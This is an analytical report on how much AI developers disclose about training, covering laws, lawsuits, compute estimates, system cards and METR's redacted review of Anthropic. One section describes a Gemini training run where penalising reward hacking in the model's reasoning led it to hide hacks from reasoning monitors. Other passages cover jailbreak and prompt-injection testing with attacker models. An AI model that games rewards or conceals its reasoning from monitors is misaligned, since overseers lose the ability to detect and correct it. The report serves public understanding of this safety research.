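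The summary contains a few new facts. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. It uses a US government list of notorious pirate sites as a signal when deciding which domains to exclude. The summary says web crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but doesn't explain why that period starts before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, according to Popular AI. That document covers all of OpenAI's systems, so readers can't tell which model was trained on which source. xAI's California disclosure is similarly broad, listing categories such as public internet data and material from third parties.

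Anthropic and Google are no more specific about websites. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reviewed 38 EU summaries and found that none of the developers had named the sites they crawled. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries contain nothing about the domains it scraped. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, which often reveal differences between the models, while Google covers whole families in one document. By December AIAL had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that still lacked one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

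Developers that have permission to use their data tend to disclose more. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports that it selected only datasets with fully permissive licences for its open model Apertus 1.5, and removed pages whose owners had opted out, even retroactively. But the public institutions behind Apertus have little commercial reason for secrecy. The Israeli company Bria AI is a better test because it sells its image models and trains them on licensed pictures. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades Bria's summaries well above those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suggests legal risk matters, but Bria also advertises its licences to customers who worry about copyright, so disclosure helps its sales.

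### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013, the state's training data law. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

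One of xAI's arguments relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and publishing it destroys its value. According to Popular AI, xAI later told the appeals court that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather.

California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The day after it sued, xAI posted a short disclosure that it said contained no trade secrets, so its case depends on whether the law requires more than that. Jones Walker, a law firm, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted disclosures without suing, which means xAI has to explain why its situation is different.

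On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction (PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had admitted that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI could still supply those facts, since courts can receive trade secrets under seal.

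xAI's free speech argument came closer to success. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How much it limits that power depends on which test the court applies:

- Under *strict scrutiny*, which xAI wants, the state must have a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Most laws fail this test.
- Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which courts often apply to commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
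- A more lenient test applies to some factual statements that businesses have to make about their products. California wants the court to use a test of this kind.

Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that AB 2013, like other commercial disclosure laws, gives people information they can use to choose between products. He said it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from a description of training data. But he also found the record too thin to show whether the law demanded more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, which falls short of the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

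The company's third argument was that AB 2013 is too vague, because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset". Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI then went to the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, where its lawyers called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Several outside groups filed briefs for the state. Columbia University's Knight Institute argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws weaken the companies' monopoly on information about their systems. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so AB 2013 remains in force.

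If the judges in xAI's case adopt strict scrutiny, companies could use the decision to challenge almost any law that makes them publish information about AI, not only those about training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, though California's supporters in the case think xAI will probably lose.

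These reported arguments don't concern the risk of copyright suits. But in November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok had trained it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. A detailed account of Grok's training sources could help these plaintiffs, which gives xAI a second possible reason to resist disclosure, though it doesn't prove that xAI acted on that reason.

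### Redaction under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, took effect on the same day as AB 2013. When a developer releases a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and languages. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any outside evaluation, and publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. SB 53 doesn't require any company to publish a model's parameter count, data sources or compute.

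The law allows developers to remove passages from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing that information. They must also keep the full text for five years. Each violation of the law carries a fine of up to $1 million.

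SB 53's duty to explain redactions is similar to the proposal that company researchers state what internal reviewers changed in their papers. It would make a developer say whether it withheld information for competitive reasons, safety reasons, or both. But the duty applies only when a company redacts a document that the law requires. Since SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose the parameter count, leaving it out doesn't count as a redaction and needs no explanation.

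New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to follow SB 53 closely, and the legislature did so in 2026. The act now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and allows redactions on similar terms. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, the act does not require them to disclose training details.

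### Compute thresholds

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models face the strictest rules. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold in California and New York is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

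The Commission's guidelines accept two ways of estimating compute. One is the 6ND rule. The other counts the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold for the EU's stricter rules but below California's and New York's. The total for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, is almost the same, at 3.6 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

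Both the EU and California count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly available, but not compute used for testing. OpenAI used three earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, so the model's total under the EU's rules would be higher than the compute for training alone.

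Developers don't have to publish a model's compute figure when it crosses a regulatory threshold. In the EU, they give the figure to the Commission in confidence, along with anything else the AI Office requests from the technical file. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act includes a form on which developers record the parameter count to at least two significant figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. European officials can therefore obtain numbers that the public has never seen, and a company has little competitive reason to object unless it fears a leak. SB 53 doesn't require a company to file its compute figure with anyone, so a report under that law shows only that the model probably used more than 10^26 operations.

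The US government briefly had a similar power under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the title of the agreement as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits, and have a board committee review internal reports on their controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) mentions no duty to publish training details or give them to the government. The auditors might see some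 training details, depending on what each company agrees to show.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The administration had also been drafting a voluntary procedure for vetting models before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the administration planned to share the procedure's details only with companies that might take part.

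## What system cards still reveal about training

None of these laws or promises requires a company to publish a model's size, token count or compute, so outsiders have to infer these numbers from its other disclosures. The newest system cards reveal more about training than their training sections suggest, because a developer often has to mention how it trained a model to explain why the model behaves well or badly.

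### Pages on training and pages on safety

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is about 247,000 characters long, and roughly 750 of those (0.3%) describe how the company trained the model. They make up two paragraphs, the longer of which could describe any of OpenAI's reasoning models since o1. The third paragraph in the same section is about test scores.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card opens with a section called "Training data and process", but *Behold Mythos!* still lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

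In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the "Model Training" section starts on page 8, and the next heading comes on page 9. The assessment of severe risks starts on page 13 and continues to at least page 92. The training section is in a chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations", so it probably covers training as a way to make Gemini safer. Comparing their lengths is a little unfair to Google, because a safety report is expected to focus on safety, and the company released a separate model card for Argon on the same day.

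Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes such cards as overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". For design details, its cards for three recent Flash models, which are among Google's smaller and cheaper models, refer readers to earlier cards. Under "Architecture", *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for 3.6 Flash, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) to the card for 3.5 Flash.

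Google published the four cards between May and September 2026 and states that each of these models is based on the one before. Google is unlikely to have pretrained a new model from scratch every month or two, so most of the improvement probably came from later training.

### Dates and family trees

OpenAI gave the opposite answer for Astra. It wrote on the EU's training data form that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which means OpenAI did a new pretraining run. The training section of Astra's system card doesn't mention this.

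The form also helps date the training run. Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, and OpenAI stopped crawling the web for it around May. OpenAI says the model's latest training data dates from no later than August 6. Astra went on sale in the EU on September 3. OpenAI most likely finalized the pretraining data in spring and added a smaller amount of newer material in post-training, which would have continued until about a month before release.

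OpenAI has moved some facts about training data from its system cards to the EU form, which few customers will read. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI still said that it used classifiers to filter out harmful material. The training section of Astra's card omits both the classifiers and the list of data sources, but the form covers them. On the form, OpenAI also says that it used its own and other companies' models to generate data for languages and tasks where real examples are scarce, and that it hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

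Google's form is less precise about dates. Asked for the latest date on which it collected training data for Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and added that it might update models later. Astra's form shows that a company can keep collecting data for months after the cutoff. Google's 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models gave the same cutoff. The company may have used many of the same web pages for both generations, although the shared date doesn't prove it.

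Anthropic seems to use more recent data than Google. The Claude 4 system card, which Willison quotes, gives March 2025 as the cutoff for its internet data, two months before the models came out, whereas Gemini 3 Pro came out ten months after its cutoff. A long gap could mean slow training, long testing or old data, and the cards don't give enough detail to tell which.

System cards can also show that two products use the same model, which helps readers avoid counting one training run twice. Anthropic states that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

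Developers tend to name the type or the number of chips they used for training, but not both. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* explains why the company's TPU chips suit large models. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said at the launch that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

The thresholds discussed in system cards are mostly about what a model can do. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, so the company needed safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI describes encrypting Astra's checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and requiring new alignment tests before its staff could use the model. It also paused work that didn't meet the new rules. These details show that OpenAI tests its models for misbehaviour before internal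 release and that a poor result can delay the release, but they don't include Astra's compute.

### Methods that safety tests give away

OpenAI tests Astra against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Other AI models, including one called GPT-Red, write these prompts. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI mentions this to show that Astra had not simply learned the habits of the attackers it trained against. In doing so, the company also confirms that it trains its models on prompts written by attacker models.

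OpenAI used a similar method against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file. The share of indirect attacks that its model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. A rival can learn from this that the approach is worth trying and roughly how well it can work, but not how many attacks OpenAI generated or how it scored them.

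xAI comes closer to giving a recipe. In its card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) explains that a language model judges how serious a piece of bad behaviour is, and xAI then lowers the reward that Grok earns for it. The company applies this penalty in two ways: in tasks designed to provoke a particular fault, and as a general deduction across several kinds of task. A competent laboratory could build a version of this from the description, though it would have to find the right size for the penalties itself.

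Safety research also reveals which training stages affect which traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* finds that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning contributed less. This surprised the researchers, who warned that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Even so, the finding would give a competitor with a badly behaved model a good idea of which stages to examine first.

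Anthropic has partly revealed the scale of its reinforcement learning in the same way. In a December 2026 post on how to measure capabilities, Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. He was arguing that a scoring flaw in even one environment can teach a model bad habits. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, faulty environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

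Admissions of failure can show where a developer ran out of time. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 responded less well than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the model's instructions in the Claude app, and left retraining for future releases.

### The penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

Google's account of a training mistake, published with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, reveals more about method than any of these. During training, Google penalised *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. In one run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes as an accident.

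A model that plans a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid such a penalty in two ways. It can stop taking the shortcut, or it can stop writing about it. Google compared the beginning and end of the run, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the answers that are typical of hacking became 26% more common.
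- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the first was small and did not produce any model Google sells, so the figures don't describe how Argon itself behaves.

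The comparison shows outsiders part of how Google's reinforcement learning works. Google penalises suspected hacks, can hide a model's reasoning from whatever assigns the penalty, and keeps enough of a training run's output to measure how a habit develops. Rivals would find the warning useful because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. But Google revealed little by publishing it, because OpenAI had issued a similar warning in March 2025.

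Google and its competitors rarely describe the reinforcement learning rewards that make a model better at mathematics or programming. The safety passages in system cards give a method's purpose and whether it worked, but usually omit its settings and the amount of data used.

### How much AI contributes to its own development

Developers also test whether their models can speed up AI research, because a model that could do all of that research might improve itself faster than people could check it. Readers can learn something from the results about how the companies now make their models.

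Anthropic has published several estimates of how much Claude raises its employees' productivity, based on their own reports. In an August 2025 survey, employees put their average gain at about 50%. For the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked 16 employees, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Self-reports like these may overstate the gains, and doubling each person's output doesn't double the speed of research anyway. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. If Claude halves the time spent on everything else, the project takes 75% as long and research moves 1.33 times as fast.

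A much larger number comes from a test in which the model has to speed up the training of a small AI model. Mythos 5 made it run 69.61 times faster, according to Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science. The test covers one well-defined programming task, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains Claude 70 times faster. Still, Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as its reason for restricting the help that Fable 5 gives with building advanced AI.

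Google was more cautious about Argon. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and reported that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. The two companies' findings are compatible, because each employee can work much faster while the whole process speeds up only a little.

If AI helps researchers find efficiency gains sooner, a given level of ability will need less training compute each year, and outsiders who judge by older models will overestimate the compute used to train new ones.

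### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI keeps a large public database of training compute, which it estimates in one of three ways depending on what the developer has disclosed. If the parameter and token counts are known, it multiplies them together and then by six (the 6ND rule). Otherwise it can estimate compute from the chips used and the length of the training run, a method the European Commission also allows. When a developer has published too little for either method, Epoch can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

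DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good model to check the first two methods on, because DeepSeek published the inputs for both. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a common assumption, the hardware method gives:

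2.664 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The second result is about 15% higher than the first. The two results would match if the chips had run at 35% of their peak speed, which is ordinary for a large run.

The match depends on which peak chip speed is used, though. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, at which the same chips are twice as fast. Using the 8-bit peak with the same 40% utilisation would give 7.6 × 10^24, more than double the first estimate. Even with exact chip-hours, the estimate still relies on a guess about utilisation.

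The estimates become much less certain when an input is missing. The table shows what an outsider could have worked out about DeepSeek-V3 from less information. Its assumptions are plausible but rough. The assumed share of parameters that are active ranges from 3.2%, as in Kimi K2, to 17.5%, as in Instella-MoE.

| What the outsider knows | What the outsider has to assume | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
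|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | Nothing | 3.3 | – |
| Chip-hours and type of chip | 30–50% utilisation | 2.8–4.7 | 1.7 |
| Active parameters | 5–20 trillion tokens | 1.1–4.4 | 4 |
| Total parameters and tokens | 3.2–17.5% of parameters active | 1.9–10.4 | 5.5 |
| Number and type of chips | 30–180 days at 20–50% utilisation | 1.1–15.8 | 15 |
| Total parameters | 5–20 trillion tokens and 3.2–17.5% active | 0.6–14.1 | 22 |

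Errors multiply, as efficiency gains do. The highest estimate is four times the lowest when only the token count is unknown, 5.5 times when only the active share is unknown, and 22 times when both are. A company can therefore disclose one figure without revealing much.

GPT-6 Astra's case is similar to the one in the fifth row, except that OpenAI hasn't given the type of chip. If 100,000 chips each ran for 30 to 120 days at 20% to 50% of a peak speed of 10^15 to 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the total could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The higher figure is 25 times the lower one, and the range includes California's threshold of 10^26. The estimate also assumes that all the chips were used for Astra the whole time, which "trained on" doesn't necessarily mean.

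### Estimates from benchmark scores

Outsiders don't know the parameter or token counts of the Claude models and know little about the hardware, so they mostly have to rely on benchmark scores to estimate training compute. Epoch can plot the scores of well-documented models against their compute, fit a curve, and read off the compute that corresponds to another model's score.

The method assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models on the curve. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold efficiency gain each year is right, a curve based on models a year older will overestimate the compute by a factor of four, and one based on models two years older by a factor of sixteen. Reinforcement learning can cause a similar error, because it can raise scores a lot for relatively little extra compute.

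Epoch grades its estimates of training compute by confidence. It treats the best as accurate to within a factor of 3 and the most speculative to within a factor of 30. If one of the most speculative estimates is 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 3.3 × 10^24, which is what DeepSeek used for V3, or as high as 3 × 10^27.

Many models don't have even a speculative estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that the chart Our World in Data builds from Epoch's figures is missing half of the models, mostly the leading ones. On a separate timeline, none of the leading models has a figure reported by its developer, and almost none from the past year has any estimate. Ritchie points out that the companies already know the numbers because regulators require them.

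### McCandlish's statement

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used much less. Some of the models below that threshold set new records for capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan said the same in the post on measuring capabilities, which also contained the company's pretraining loss figures.

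Outsiders who estimated training compute from the data centres available to Anthropic had tended to expect higher totals. A cluster equivalent to 250,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows how much compute Anthropic could have used on one run. Kaplan said the company still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He attributed the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, and thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations.

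Anthropic had made a similar remark in early 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded the exchange. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $30 million buys 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which is compatible with McCandlish's statement because a model could use four times that amount of compute and still stay below 10^26 FLOP.

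McCandlish's statement shows that informal guesses about Anthropic's training compute were too high, as one would expect if its efficiency had improved faster than outsiders assumed. It doesn't show that Epoch's published estimates were wrong, because Epoch had none for most of these models, and a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model that really used 9 × 10^25 would be well within a factor of 30.

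Anthropic had a reason to make the disclosure. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has wanted the law's compute threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25, and its case is stronger if leading models fall below the present line. The statement also reflects well on its engineers. But lying would be risky for Anthropic, since the EU's AI Office can ask for the real figures.

The statement covers "most" models, so one or two of the largest may be exceptions. McCandlish didn't give a compute total for any model. The answer can also depend on whether the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's rules generally require.

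An upper limit on compute limits a model's size. If Anthropic trained a model on 30 trillion tokens and used less than 10^26 FLOP, the model has fewer than about 560 billion active parameters. If it used only 10 trillion tokens, the limit is about 1.7 trillion parameters. Anthropic hasn't published the token count, so rivals can't tell which limit applies, or how far below it the model is.

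## What Anthropic redacted from METR's review

The nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and saw many of the figures that everyone else has to estimate. It published its findings on November 5, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Companies rarely explain why they leave a number out of a system card, but METR recorded what kind of material Anthropic removed and the reason the company gave.

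METR is based in Berkeley, California, and is funded by donations. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so Anthropic was sharing confidential information with people who also work with its competitors. To prevent leaks, METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive material to certain people within the organisation (METR, 2026).

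Anthropic had shown METR private material before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had also read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of another report. METR still criticised the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't give enough evidence to establish this.

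### What METR saw, and on what terms

The new assessment was much more thorough. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working on it between August 12 and October 29, and interviewed Anthropic's employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, most of which system cards omit. The list includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

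*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic and METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it, which is why outsiders know about the redactions. Without that right, METR would have had to either publish nothing or present the weaker public evidence as if it were the whole case.

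These terms didn't protect METR from losing access to evidence before studying it. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so it can't tell readers what the check would have shown.

### The evidence behind the estimate

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

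Readers can check part of the case. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores on it, including those of unreleased Anthropic models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore compatible with both hardly any acceleration and more than a doubling of the pace. METR also relied on evidence that it wasn't allowed to publish.

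METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items it could not describe, and they correspond roughly to these findings:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with index scores | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | AI is probably responsible for about 80%, and faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
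| Will something slow it down? | METR saw no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
| What comes next? | Staff saw "signs of life" of more autonomous AI research | Details of forecasts |

The missing estimates of algorithmic progress matter because METR had ruled out faster growth in compute. If compute growth had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and kept supplying the same amount, everything else, mainly better algorithms and data, would have to contribute three times as much as before for the total to double. If compute growth had supplied only a quarter, everything else would have to contribute about 2.3 times as much. With the removed estimates, readers might have been able to tell which case is closer to the truth, and so how much Anthropic's methods had improved.

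The bottlenecks matter most for future progress. If researchers still had to wait for chips, for example, the acceleration would soon level off. METR found no such limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, which Mowshowitz regretted. A reader who expects a chip shortage to slow Anthropic down therefore can't see why METR disagrees.

The public version of the review includes results from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Anthropic's messaging system. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic redacted the intermediate measures that influenced METR more.

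METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. METR didn't give an example. The name of a metric may itself be secret, because it would show competitors what Anthropic monitors to tell whether a training run is going well.

### One reason that serves two purposes

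Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is consistent with both a safety concern about speeding up AI development and a wish to protect Anthropic's lead, and it doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

Anthropic's other statements emphasize commercial reasons more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October while METR was still working on its review, gave two reasons for not sharing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". In December, Pip White, the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the removed information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers (White,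 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

The individual redactions don't separate the motives either. A description of a bottleneck could help another laboratory decide whether to hire engineers or buy chips, which would speed it up and make it a stronger competitor. An estimate of algorithmic progress is less useful, because a rival that learned Anthropic's methods had improved threefold would still have to find the improvements, but it might persuade the rival's investors that there was more to find. Forecasts of a future model look mostly commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors would have wanted to see the forecasts, although there is no sign that Anthropic made any cut because of the sale.

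The redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration, which is alarming to anyone who fears that AI will improve itself faster than people can check it. This also let rivals learn that AI-assisted research was working. But a company about to sell shares has little to lose from an independent finding that its products are improving twice as fast.

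### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report with a version it read in confidence. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version, which Brinsa quotes, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two.

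The public report's statement that the acceleration factor was below two was consistent with Anthropic's best guess. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. But readers who saw only the public statement might reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and conclude that a doubling was still some way off, when the private version indicated that it might already have happened. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani reported.

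Benzinga (2026) repeated the firmer version in its August news coverage, reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The article also said Anthropic had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. So the public report admitted uncertainty but left out how close the estimate was to two.

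The factors in Anthropic's report and METR's review measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared October 2026 with an earlier period in which Anthropic already had some help from AI. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI was responsible for 0.8 of that increase, the additional help from AI raised the rate from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Including the help AI already gave in the earlier period would make the full effect larger. METR's estimate for October therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was false. METR bases its criticism on what the company had written privately at the time.

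The difference affected a safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, later went further. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she did not present this as METR's official view.

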